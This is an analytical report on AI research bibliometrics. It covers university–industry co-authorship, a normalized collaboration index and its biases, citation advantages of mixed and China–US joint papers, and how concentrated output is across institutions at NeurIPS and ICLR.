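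The choice of venue explains part of this range. By Färber and Tampakis's figures, 14% of papers in a separate sample from five major AI conferences had both university and company authors, nearly three times the share for journals and conferences in general. Companies also concentrate on the leading venues in language processing, where they had an author on 35% of papers at EMNLP but only 18% of workshop papers.

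Estimates also depend on how a study identifies companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai's counts imply that 11% of AAAI and IJCAI papers had a company author, while Li and colleagues' study of 13 conferences found around 25% for the same two. Both methods probably have faults. Li and colleagues' list of company keywords includes "tech", which could cause Georgia Tech to be counted as a company. Yamauchi and Katsurai relied mainly on a public registry and counted an institution as industry only if the registry classed it as a company, so they might have missed some corporate laboratories that the registry classed as a "facility".

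The lower figure may be too low. Li and colleagues list IBM Research among the main industry partners at AAAI and IJCAI, but IBM isn't among Yamauchi and Katsurai's top ten companies, even though the tenth has only 21 papers.

### Has the mixed share fallen since 2021?

The share of papers written jointly by academic and company authors rose before 2021. At the three conferences covered by *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, it rose by 3.6% a year between 2015 and 2019, while the academic-only share fell by 2.9% a year. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the share was flat until 2017, rose to a peak in 2020–2021, and then declined. In language processing, the share of papers with a company author peaked at 36% in 2022.

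Maganur and Kejriwal's preprints also seem to show a decline, but it disappears when they reassign the papers whose sector is unknown. The third column below leaves those papers out instead.

| Year | Unknown sector | Mixed, as recorded | Mixed, known papers only | Mixed, after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32% | 20.2% | 29.7% | 26.6% |
| 2022 | 30% | 21.5% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
| 2023 | 28% | 21.2% | 29.6% | 24.6% |
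| 2024 | 29% | 19.4% | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 37% | 16.6% | 26.2% | 27.6% |

The recorded share falls when more papers have unknown affiliations. If the proportion of papers with unknown affiliations had stayed at its 2021 level, the recorded share for 2025 would have been 17.8%, so the increase in these papers accounts for 1.2 points of the 3.6-point fall.

Much of this may come from December 2025, when only 12 of more than 3,000 papers in Maganur and Kejriwal's data were mixed, compared with a usual monthly share of 15% to 25%. They regard that month's data as incomplete and exclude it when they interpret trends, but the annual totals appear to include it. Without December, the 2025 figure is about 17.8%.

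The other 2.4 points reflect a real difference among papers with a known sector. Reassigning the unknown papers cancels this difference because about 20% of those that Maganur and Kejriwal inspected from 2021 were mixed, compared with 30% of those from 2025. If the 2025 sample had also been 20% mixed, the final figure would have been 23.9%, a fall of nearly three points.

Each sample has only 50 papers, so the reassigned share could plausibly be from 23% to 30% in 2021 and from 23% to 32% in 2025. A collapse in collaboration is very unlikely, but the samples are too small to show whether it fell or rose slightly. The much larger fall that Li and colleagues report for machine learning conferences is probably an artefact of missing affiliations.

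### Comparing mixed papers with chance

Because larger teams are more likely to include both sectors by chance, Maganur and Kejriwal also calculate a Normalized Collaboration Index:

index = observed mixed share ÷ expected mixed share

To find the expected share, they imagine drawing every author at random from one large pool. If a is the academic share of the pool and i is the industry share, a paper with k authors is entirely academic with probability aᵏ and entirely industrial with probability iᵏ. The only remaining possibility is a mixed paper:

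probability of a mixed paper = 1 − aᵏ − iᵏ

Their published figures imply a pool that is about 72% academic and 28% industry. If five authors were drawn at random from that pool, the probability of getting both academic and industry authors would be 1 − 0.72⁵ − 0.28⁵ = 0.805. If 20% of five-author papers are actually mixed, the index is 0.20 ÷ 0.805, or about 0.25.

| Number of authors | Expected mixed share |
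|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 96% |

Maganur and Kejriwal average this probability over all the papers in a month, using each paper's own team size. An index of 1 would mean that the two sectors mixed as often as they would under random drawing. The index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after they reassigned the unknown papers, and it had no sustained upward trend. Within subfields, it was flat in language processing and machine learning and rose modestly in research on how people interact with computers, where it was lowest.

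Two of their choices lower the index. First, they keep unknown papers in the total when they calculate the observed share, but these papers can never count as mixed. With a third of papers unknown, perfectly random mixing would give an index of only about 0.67. Reassignment removes this problem.

They also assume that half of the authors on every mixed paper work in industry. If the true proportion were a quarter, industry's share of the pool would fall from 28% to about 20%. The expected share for five authors would drop to 0.67, and the index in the example would rise from 0.25 to 0.30, which is still far below 1.

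### Is collaboration "suppressed"?

Maganur and Kejriwal conclude from the low scores that collaboration between universities and companies is "suppressed". They suggest the cost of computing may be a cause, because it restricts access to the most advanced research.

The index compares actual collaborations with those expected if authors chose partners regardless of where they work. Because people mostly write papers with their colleagues, any trait that colleagues share will score below 1, whether or not it affects anyone's choice of partner.

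To see how large this effect is, suppose we ignore what institutions do and paint each one red or blue at random, with 28% red. A paper from one institution can never contain both colours. A paper from two institutions contains both 40% of the time, and a paper from three does so 60% of the time, by the same formula as before. We can then use Tang and colleagues' 2019 figure of 38.4% for papers with several institutions, and assume that half of these have two institutions and half have three:

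share with both colours = 0.192 × 0.40 + 0.192 × 0.60 = 0.19

For papers with five authors, the index would be 0.19 ÷ 0.805, or about 0.24. That is almost the same as the 0.25 in the earlier example, even though the colours here are meaningless and there is no barrier between red and blue.

This doesn't prove that universities and companies mix freely. Random colours would reproduce the reassigned mixed share of about 27% only if roughly 54% of papers had more than one institution. If the real rate among recent preprints is higher, university and company researchers are choosing each other less often than chance would suggest, and if it is lower, more often. Maganur and Kejriwal don't report this rate, which would settle the question.

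Changes in the index over time are more informative than its level, and they give little support to the idea that the generative AI boom reduced collaboration between universities and companies. The index was already low in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

Even the trend in the index should be interpreted with care, because the expected share of mixed papers rises as teams grow. Going from four authors to five raises it from 0.73 to 0.80, so the observed share must grow by about a tenth to keep the index level. If a university team adds another colleague from the same laboratory, the expected share rises even though the paper is no more likely to be mixed. The index could therefore fall without any change in relations between universities and companies.

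### Who works with whom

According to Tang and colleagues, the five pairs of institutions in the same country that wrote the most AI papers together between 2010 and 2019 were each no more than 13 kilometres apart. MIT and Harvard wrote the most, with 273 papers.

The most frequent international pair, Microsoft and the University of Science and Technology of China, wrote even more papers together, 367. Tang and colleagues place Microsoft in the United States, some 9,400 kilometres from the university. But Yamauchi and Katsurai, who count Microsoft's laboratories separately, found that Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing had more mixed papers than any other company laboratory. Some of the partnerships recorded as long-distance were therefore probably between institutions much closer together.

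At AAAI and IJCAI, Microsoft's laboratories worked especially often with Tsinghua and Peking universities, while Alibaba's most frequent partner was Zhejiang University, in its home city of Hangzhou. A few such partnerships can change the overall trend. Alibaba was not among the five most active institutions in mixed papers in 2017, but it led in 2019 with 90 and in 2021 with 137. Its count had fallen to 61 by 2023, and this drop may explain part of the decline Yamauchi and Katsurai found after the peak.

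About 80% of the mixed papers at these two conferences had an academic first author, so Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that universities mainly lead the work. That conclusion is reasonable for the writing but less certain for the research, because a student who does a company's project during an internship, with its computers and supervision, may still be listed first under the university's name.

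In language model research more broadly, Li, Dinh and colleagues found that Stanford and Tsinghua had the strongest links to other well-connected institutions. Of the 9,320 institutions in their network, 78% were connected to one another through a chain of co-authors. A Spanish institute for construction research was among the institutions that most often lay on the shortest path between others. It may connect different fields, but this unexpected result could also come from a few unusual papers or an error in the affiliations.

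### Closed groups and repeated partnerships

Li and colleagues studied the networks of individual authors at leading conferences. Their clustering coefficient measures how often two people who have both written with the same author have also written with each other, giving more weight to frequent partners. A value near 1 means researchers work in closed groups.

Among the 1,000 most productive authors in each subfield, clustering fell in all five subfields between 2000–2004 and 2020–2024, ending at 0.32 in general AI and 0.55 in web and search research. It fell even though growing teams should have raised it, since everyone on a paper becomes linked to everyone else. But 1,000 people are a much smaller part of the field than they were in 2000, so the recent networks leave out more of each person's collaborators.

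Researchers also seem to return to the same partners more often. Li and colleagues compared each author's collaborators in neighbouring five-year periods, using the Jaccard coefficient:

overlap = collaborators in both periods ÷ collaborators in either period

Someone with 20 collaborators in one period and 30 in the next, 7 of them the same people, would have 43 different collaborators in total and an overlap of 7 ÷ 43, or 0.16. The average overlap was between 0.01 and 0.03 at the start of the century and reached 0.16 in general AI by the latest comparison.

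Part of this rise could come from the sample, which was the 3,000 most productive authors in each subfield. If they were ranked on the whole period from 2000 to 2024, many would have published little or nothing in the early years, and those who weren't yet active couldn't have kept any collaborators.

Li and colleagues suggest that lasting links between companies such as OpenAI and universities such as Stanford may explain why partnerships between researchers have grown more stable. Their measure can't test this because it tracks people rather than institutions, so long-term co-authors at the same institution also count as a stable partnership.

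### Do mixed papers receive more citations?

Färber and Tampakis compared citations to about 72,000 university papers, 1,500 company papers and 3,800 papers written by universities and companies together, all published from 2012 onwards. Because a few heavily cited papers distort the mean citation counts, they also scored each paper from 1 (the least-cited half) to 6 (the most-cited 1%) and averaged the scores.

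| Measure | University only | Company only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations, all AI papers | about 17 | 83.6 | 70 |
| Average score, all AI papers | 1.91 | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| Average score, five AI conferences | 1.88 | 2.11 | 2.21 |
| Average score, electrical engineering | 1.98 | 1.95 | 2.24 |

Company papers have the highest mean, but mixed papers have the highest average score. A few extremely successful papers account for the difference. Without Google's papers, the company mean falls by half, to 41.3.

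Mixed papers have an advantage over university papers of 0.76 points across all AI papers but only 0.33 at the five conferences, so much of the larger gap seems to reflect where the papers appeared. The 0.33 points are close to the 0.26-point advantage of mixed papers in electrical engineering, where company-only papers have no advantage. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) cites a similar pattern in Italian science, where mixed papers had the greatest impact and company-only papers had less than academic ones. Mixed papers may therefore do well for reasons that have little to do with AI.

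One such reason could be their larger teams, which Färber and Tampakis don't control for. They cite Klinger and colleagues' analysis of about 90,000 preprints, in which papers with a company author still had more citations after adjustments for year, topic and the number of institutions. The number of institutions is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but well-known researchers and better computing resources still could.

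Subject matter may not explain much either. Yamauchi and Katsurai trained a language model to tell mixed papers from academic ones by their abstracts, and it was right only 61% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give about 50%. However, if they mislabelled some company laboratories as academic, the two groups would look more alike than they are.

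## Which countries write AI papers, and how often do they write them together?

China writes more AI papers than any other country, but the United States still has slightly more of the most-cited ones. Each country is the other's most frequent foreign partner, although their joint papers have probably made up a shrinking share of the total since about 2019.

### Shares of papers, citations and conference talks

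In Hung's figures, China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. Other estimates for China are lower, mostly because many records lack a country. China's share rose unevenly. It reached 28.7% in 2010, dropped to 17.0% in 2015 and was still only 20.6% in 2020. Some of this swing may come from changes in the database's coverage of Chinese journals and conferences.

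The United States does better on measures that give more weight to prominent papers. Stanford HAI lists each year's 100 most-cited AI papers and credits countries by full counting, which gives every country on a paper full credit for it. *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), from the AI World project to map AI organisations, counts the affiliations on papers at ICLR 2026. At that conference, 4% of papers were presented as full talks (orals).

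| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI papers, 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2021 | 33 | 64 |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2023 | 34 | 50 |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Affiliations on ICLR 2026 posters | about 40% | about 30% |
| Affiliations on ICLR 2026 orals | about 30% | about 40% |

The United States had 14 fewer papers in the top 100 in 2023 than in 2021, while China had one more, so China's gains don't explain most of the American decline. China gained seven more in 2024, but that year's list is the most likely to change as citations accumulate.

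The top papers were also unusually international in 2024. The ten countries and territories in Stanford HAI's chart received a total of 155 credits for 100 papers, up from 119 in 2023.

Topic choice may be one reason for the difference between posters and orals at ICLR. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a Chinese news article about a survey of 118,000 recent AI papers, reports that research in mainland China is the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. It may be harder for a paper to stand out when many others address the same problem. This is a guess, and the difference could also reflect differences in quality, or reviewers who recognise well-known groups from their preprints.

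According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), China also overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. That year, 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles that the ACM published had a corresponding author in China, double the 2020 figure.

### India, the European Union and smaller producers

India's share of AI papers grew from 1.1% in 2000 to 9.8% in 2025, according to Hung. In Stanford HAI's count for 2024, India passed the United States, by 7.6% to 7.3%, but nearly 40% of that count has no known country, so the gap is too small to show which country published more. India appeared on 4 of that year's 100 most-cited papers, while Singapore, with less than a tenth of India's output, appeared on 6.

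The share of papers from the 27 members of the European Union fell from 29.5% in 2000 to 12.4% in 2025. Their output may still have grown, because the world total has grown so much. Stanford HAI reports that Europe had 11.1% of publications but 19.5% of citations in 2024. Its ratio of citations to publications was close to that of the United States (7.3% of publications and 12.6% of citations) and well above China's (17.8% and 20.6%).

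AI World compared the largest contributors to ICLR 2026 from outside the United States and China, and found that Singapore and South Korea were competitive with the whole EU. Counting only large contributors understates the EU's output if its research is spread over many medium-sized universities.

The EU's leading producers of AI papers have weaker ties with one another than their size would suggest. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied nearly 2 million AI papers in OpenAlex from 1990 to 2021. France, Germany and Italy had strong ties with smaller neighbours but not with each other.

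To identify strong ties, Gallo and colleagues had to correct for size. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia. But those 52 papers were 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were only 5% of Italy's. They therefore estimated how many papers each pair of countries would write together if partners were random, given each country's total number of collaborations and partners. The score for a pair is:

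z = (observed papers − expected papers) ÷ standard deviation of the random results

A tie counted as significant if its average score over 2017–2021 was above 2. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries. China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with which it has historical links, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. China and the United States did not have a significant tie with each other, despite writing thousands of papers together.

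Countries that publish little appear mainly as partners of those that publish more. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) found that at least one of China, the EU and the United States took part in 90% of international papers in computer science. About 41% of all international papers involved only those three, and 49% combined at least one of them with another country.

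Sub-Saharan Africa contributed 1.3% of AI publications in 2024 and Latin America 1.9%, based on Stanford HAI's figures with publications of unknown region excluded. The count covers only publications in English, so it may understate Latin America's share in particular.

### Two measures of cross-border work

The simplest measure of international collaboration is the share of papers with authors in two or more countries. In Li and colleagues' conference data for 2020–2024, this was 40.1% in computer vision, 38.0% in web and search research and 30.8% in language processing, where it had started at 11.2%. (Their much lower figure for machine learning is probably an artefact of missing affiliations.)

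The survey that Caixin describes covers a later period, from early 2025 to early 2026. The rate of collaboration was about 60% between institutions and 29.9% between countries. If the 29.9% is a share of all papers, it is close to the conference results. If it is a share of the collaborative papers, only about 18% of all papers involved international collaboration.

Li and colleagues also measured the share of author pairs that cross a border. A paper with n authors has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. If m of those pairs have authors in different countries, then:

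cross-border pair share = m ÷ [n(n − 1) ÷ 2]

When only one author works abroad, that person forms a cross-border pair with each of the other n − 1 authors, so the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ n. The score therefore falls as the team grows, even though the paper is just as international by the first measure.

| Authors on the paper | One author abroad | Half the authors abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
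| 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 6 | 33% | 60% |
| 10 | 20% | 56% |

The two measures can also move in opposite directions across a whole field. For example, a conference might publish ten papers in each of two years. In the first year, every paper has two authors, and on three papers the two authors are in different countries. In the second year, every paper has five authors, and on four papers one author is in a different country from the rest.

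| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that cross a border | 30% | 40% |
| Average share of pairs that cross a border | 30% | 16% |

This is roughly what happened in computer vision and in web and search research. The share of international papers kept rising there, while the pair share peaked in most subfields in 2010–2014 and then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that it fell mainly because academic exchange between China and the United States declined.

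Larger teams, rather than politics, could explain much of the decline in the share of co-author pairs that cross a border. When a team with one foreign author grows from three people to five, that share drops from 67% to 40%. The decline also began several years before the main American restrictions on research with China, which fits poorly with a political explanation.

Li and colleagues' explanation for the earlier rise is weaker still. They link the jump in general AI's pair share, from 17.0% in 2005–2009 to 28.6% in 2010–2014, to deep learning and especially to the Google Brain project. But that project began as a collaboration between Google and Stanford, which are near each other in California, and a single project can't have changed a whole subfield's average by much.

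The pair measure is still useful for showing how evenly authors are divided between countries. Comparing papers with the same number of authors would remove most of the distortion.

### How much do China and the United States write together?

Chinese and American researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, cites a count of 64,325 joint papers from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as the next pair, the United States and the United Kingdom. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) uses data from Georgetown University and reports more than 46,000 joint papers over the past decade.

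Those counts average about 5,400 and 4,600 papers a year. They come from different databases with different definitions of AI, so the apparent fall isn't evidence of a trend.

In Li and colleagues' conference data for 2020–2024, links between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration. The United States took part in 34.6% and China in 29.8%. If these percentages share the same base, the United States was the partner in about 42% of China's international collaboration, and China was the partner in about 36% of US international collaboration.

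*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) reports similar figures. More than 70% of China's AI papers had no foreign author, and fewer than 12% had an American one. If the actual figures are close to those limits, about 40% of China's international papers had an American author.

Joint papers by researchers in China and the U.S. became common only recently. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, found fewer than 1,000 a year before 2010. They counted only papers whose last author worked in one of the two countries, so the real number was somewhat higher. According to the 2023 AI Index, which Li and colleagues cite, the annual number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. That is average growth of about 13% a year, but the number grew only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. The pandemic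 may be partly responsible for the slowdown, since it stopped most travel.

Later evidence suggests that the slowdown lasted. The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analyzed 1.4 million Web of Science publications over 25 years. She found that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of publications written jointly by Chinese and American researchers has declined in recent years. This is compatible with the growth that the AI Index found up to 2021, because the number of joint papers can rise while their share falls.

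In Li and colleagues' data, China and the United States were still the most frequent pair in 2020–2024. Some researchers describe a much larger change than these data show. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that there had been "very few, if any, collaborations" between the two countries, which may be accurate for Ren's own circle.

There seems to be no comparable count of joint papers for 2025 or 2026. Anyone who makes one from OpenAlex will have to deal with its missing affiliations.

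### Do joint papers have more influence?

AlShebli and colleagues studied about 5.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who is often the head of the laboratory, and counted its citations in its first two years. They then compared each joint paper with papers led from the same country that had no author from the other country, matching them on publication year, team size and last-author institution.

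Throughout the period, papers led from China received more citations when they had American co-authors. Papers led from the United States were cited as often with Chinese co-authors as without them in the first decade, but clearly more often with them in the last five years. The average citation advantage of these collaborations was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science.

This result held when AlShebli and colleagues compared papers with the same last author, counted citations over five years instead of two, or required the first author to work in the other country. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences, including ICML and NeurIPS, where reviewers don't see authors' names.

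The comparison between papers with the same last author is the most persuasive, since it rules out the explanation that only the best-known laboratories have foreign partners. But the head of a laboratory may save foreign partnerships for the most promising projects, or attract foreign partners only when a project is already going well. In either case, the result would not mean that collaboration itself improved the paper.

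Joint papers may also draw more citations because they have two home audiences. AlShebli and colleagues tried to rule out favouritism by ignoring American citations to papers led from the United States, and Chinese citations to papers led from China. But this still counts Chinese citations to American-led papers, the citations a Chinese co-author is most likely to bring. A better test would ignore citations from both countries.

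China may depend less on the US-China partnership than the United States does. Among the most productive countries, China was the partner with which American-led papers earned the most citations. China's papers with India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada were cited more than its papers with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the data end before most of the work on large language models.

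### Why did the partnership stop growing so quickly?

The simplest explanation for a falling share of international papers is that Chinese researchers now have more potential partners at home. If China's output grows from 100 to 200 papers a year and its international papers increase from 30 to 45, the international share falls from 30% to 22.5% even though the number of international papers rises by 50%.

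*The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes this case with data from Scopus. China's share of internationally co-authored papers fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields studied, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If American security policy were the main cause, we would expect a larger fall in engineering than in psychology, because engineering is more likely to have military uses.

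This is good evidence against policies aimed at particular fields as the cause. It is weaker evidence against visa restrictions, the pandemic or a general fear of investigation, all of which could affect every field. Growth in domestic research also can't fully explain the change in collaboration between China and the United States. Gallo and colleagues calculated the expected number of joint papers from each country's international collaborations alone, so domestic papers don't affect it. The number of papers written jointly by the two countries grew between 2000 and 2021, but it fell further below the expected number.

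China's ties with France, Italy, Canada and Japan moved in the opposite direction, becoming stronger by the same measure, while its ties with the United Kingdom and Germany became weaker. The growth of Chinese research alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but most of the period was too early for recent American policy to be the cause.

American policy probably did have an effect later. The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The clearest evidence comes from the life sciences, where research cited by AlShebli and colleagues shows a marked fall in joint work after the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists in 2018. Scientists interviewed for that research said the investigations had made them reluctant to work with Chinese institutions. AI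 researchers describe similar fears to The Wire China, but interviews can't show how many joint papers were never written as a result.

Joint papers depend heavily on people who have worked in both countries, so visas and migration matter. AlShebli and colleagues compared researchers who had moved with similar researchers in the same country who had not.

| Researchers | Papers with the other country, movers | Papers with the other country, others |
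|---|---|---|
| In China, moved from the United States | 54.5% | 2.8% |
| In the United States, moved from China | 42.2% | 1.5% |

A researcher who returns to China may therefore write as many joint papers as before for a while. Some of the early papers probably came from projects that started before the move. In the years after the move, the rate of joint papers fell from 57% to about 36% for researchers who went to China, but rose from 45% to 51% for those who went to the United States.

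The larger loss of joint papers may come from people who never move to the United States. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students there has fallen steadily in recent years, and Stanford HAI reports a steep drop in AI researchers moving there. One American professor told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking universities. Fewer students now would mean fewer joint papers for many years, mostly after the period the detailed studies cover.

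New restrictions could reduce the number further. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2026. The bill would stop researchers from using federal funds to work with blacklisted Chinese entities, including on co-authored papers.

Chinese organisations have also discouraged participation in American-run conferences. In March 2026, NeurIPS published rules that appeared to ban many Chinese companies and institutions under US sanctions, along with their collaborators. It apologised and reversed the rules four days later, saying it had meant a much narrower list. By then, the China Association for Science and Technology (*Statement*, 2026) had stopped funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and offered the money for domestic or other international conferences.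 The association also stopped recognising papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work.

A fall in joint papers at NeurIPS 2026 would therefore be hard to interpret, because authors who avoided the conference could have submitted the same papers, with the same American co-authors, elsewhere. If they chose Chinese conferences that international databases cover poorly, the collaboration would seem to have disappeared.

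## Is AI output concentrated in a few institutions?

No single institution dominates AI publishing. Tsinghua University, the largest producer at ICLR 2026, had an author on about 6% of the accepted papers. But 20 leading institutions supply roughly a third to a half of the authors at the main machine learning conferences. Their share seems to have risen during the 2010s and then levelled off, while Chinese universities replaced American institutions at the top.

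### What happened after deep learning took off

The main historical evidence comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which covers 171,394 papers from 57 selective computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, CVPR and ACL. The other 47 dealt with subjects such as algorithms, software engineering and mobile computing.

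They took 2012 as the turning point. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors, won the ImageNet image recognition contest. Few researchers had foreseen the result, so organisations are unlikely to have changed their plans in advance.

To estimate what would have happened without deep learning, Ahmed and Wahed used the generalized synthetic control method, which works in three steps:

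1. Find the trends that the 47 non-AI conferences shared.
2. Measure how closely each AI conference followed those trends before 2012.
3. Project each AI conference forward as if it had kept following them, allowing for its total number of papers.

The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the projected number, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012 to 2019. The table gives it in papers per conference per year. Universities are grouped by 2018 QS World University Ranking.

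| Group | Full counting | Split among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The first column counts a paper once for every group that has an author on it. The second column divides each paper among its authors, then divides each author's share among that author's affiliations. By the second measure, every group of universities outside the top 50 fell below its projection. Universities ranked 51–200 appeared on about as many papers as projected, but they supplied a smaller share of the authors.

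The technology companies' gain had grown to about 180 papers per conference by 2019. Much of it came from a few very large companies. When Ahmed and Wahed excluded the ten largest technology companies, the gain for all companies fell from 47 papers to 20.

Companies mostly gained through joint work with universities, especially highly ranked ones. Papers that companies wrote with the top 50 universities rose by 26 per conference per year, compared with 4 for papers written with universities ranked 301–500. Jácome de Moura and colleagues (2024) studied how a few companies and universities came to dominate AI knowledge, and also found that the two groups collaborated closely on conference papers from 2013 to 2022.

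### Was computing power the cause?

Ahmed and Wahed argue that the cost of computing power drove these changes, creating a "compute divide". They checked their method by moving the turning point back to 2009 and, separately, by treating software engineering conferences as the AI ones. Neither test produced a significant effect. This makes it less likely that the method created the result, but other changes that affected AI after 2012 could still explain it.

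Companies held large private datasets, had new commercial reasons to work on AI, and hired professors and offered very high salaries. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018.

Their more direct test uses OpenAI's estimates of the computing power behind each year's best-known models. Company papers rose with these estimates after 2012. But the estimate is the same for every organisation in a given year, so anything else that grew quickly over the period, such as salaries, would give a similar result. A stronger test would compare organisations that gained computing power with similar ones that didn't.

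They also compared the vocabulary of AAAI abstracts. Large companies and top universities mentioned graphics processors more often, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and computational cost. This fits the compute explanation, but the same pattern would appear if companies had simply hired most of the deep learning specialists.

Extra papers also don't necessarily mean a larger share. The method assumes that each group gains a fixed number of papers for every paper a conference adds. For the top 50 universities that number is 0.282, but they had authors on 35.3% of papers across the whole dataset. If an AI conference grew by 300 papers and these universities kept a 35.3% share, they would gain 106 papers rather than the 85 the method predicts, and the extra 21 would look like an effect of deep learning.

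| Group | Share of all papers | Expected per added paper | Apparent effect of 300 added papers | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 12.3% | 0.069 | +16 | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 35.3% | 0.282 | +21 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 10.6% | 0.126 | −6 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 11.7% | 0.155 | −11 | −5.6 |

The figure of 300 is illustrative, and other parts of the model may account for some of the difference. But constant shares in a growing conference could explain much of the university results. They explain less of the companies' gain, which the raw data also support. The share of papers with a company author rose at all ten AI conferences and showed no consistent trend at the other conferences.

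Companies may also have moved researchers from other subjects into AI. If so, they would have published fewer papers at the comparison conferences, and the projection would be too low. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that their later estimates for companies could be too high for this reason.

They describe lower-ranked universities as "crowded out", but the estimates show only that these universities published fewer papers than projected, which could still be more than they published before.

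### The largest producers in 2025 and 2026

Paper Copilot lists the eight most frequent affiliations at NeurIPS 2025, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* does the same for ICLR.

| Institution | NeurIPS 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 859 | 702 |
| Peking University | 607 | 473 |
| Google | 550 | outside the top eight |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 517 | 550 |
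| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 464 | 476 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 461 | 424 |
| Zhejiang University | 456 | 604 |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | 439 | 387 |
| Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | outside the top eight | 482 |

These are probably counts of authors, because Tsinghua had only about 330 papers at ICLR. If so, the top eight supplied at most 17% of the authors with a known country at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR. (The true figures are a little lower, since the calculation uses only the eight countries that Paper Copilot lists.)

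The apparent rise between the two conferences is doubtful. American entries fell from 9,058 to 5,251, and British, Canadian and German entries fell by about half, while Chinese entries fell by only 5%. Researchers can't have changed countries that quickly, so the ICLR data are probably missing many Western affiliations.

Counts of papers allow a better estimate for ICLR. SuanNi, in *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026*, gives figures that seem to come from AI World's analysis. Each institution gets one credit for every paper it appears on, which makes 12,571 credits in total. (SuanNi calls the 5,000 Chinese credits "papers", but ICLR (2026) reports in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* that it accepted only 5,355 papers from the whole world.)

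Tsinghua had 331 credits, or 2.6% of the total. No other institution had more, so the top ten together had at most 26%. The counts published for ten of the leading institutions imply that the top ten's share was at least about 14%.

The Herfindahl index can never be higher than the largest single share, so by the same figures it was at most 0.026. Output was therefore spread at least as widely as it would be among 38 equal-sized institutions.

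Nobody seems to have published the top-50 share or the number of institutions for either conference. The computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy has put a full dataset of ICLR 2026 affiliations on GitHub, so anyone could calculate both for that conference.

### Three ways to count ICLR 2026

Lopushanskyy's dataset supports full, first-author and fractional counting, and the choice of method affects who appears to lead. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes the results.

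| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Full counting, top 50 institutions only | Mainland China about 44%, United States about 32% |
| First author only | Tsinghua first with 174 papers, followed by Zhejiang, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking |
| Fractional counting, all institutions | Mainland China 28.1%, United States 28.3% |

China's share falls from 44% to 28.1% partly because the first figure covers only the 50 largest contributors, which leaves out countries whose research is spread over many smaller institutions. In AI World's count of all institutions, China's share was about 40%.

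Much of the remaining difference probably comes from papers with several Chinese institutions. If Tsinghua, Peking and Alibaba write one paper together and Stanford writes another alone, full counting by institution gives China three of the four credits, while fractional counting gives each country half the credit.

The fractional figures also leave 43.6% for the rest of the world, compared with 30% in AI World's count. Lopushanskyy's figure excludes Hong Kong, which may explain part of the difference. The dataset may also lack a country for some institutions, which would make both the Chinese and American shares too low.

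Tsinghua looks more dominant when only the first author's institution gets credit for a paper. Its count falls from 332 papers to 174, but its share of all credits rises from 2.6% to 3.2% because the total number of credits falls proportionally more. Tsinghua had the first author on 52% of its papers, compared with an average of about 43% for all institutions.
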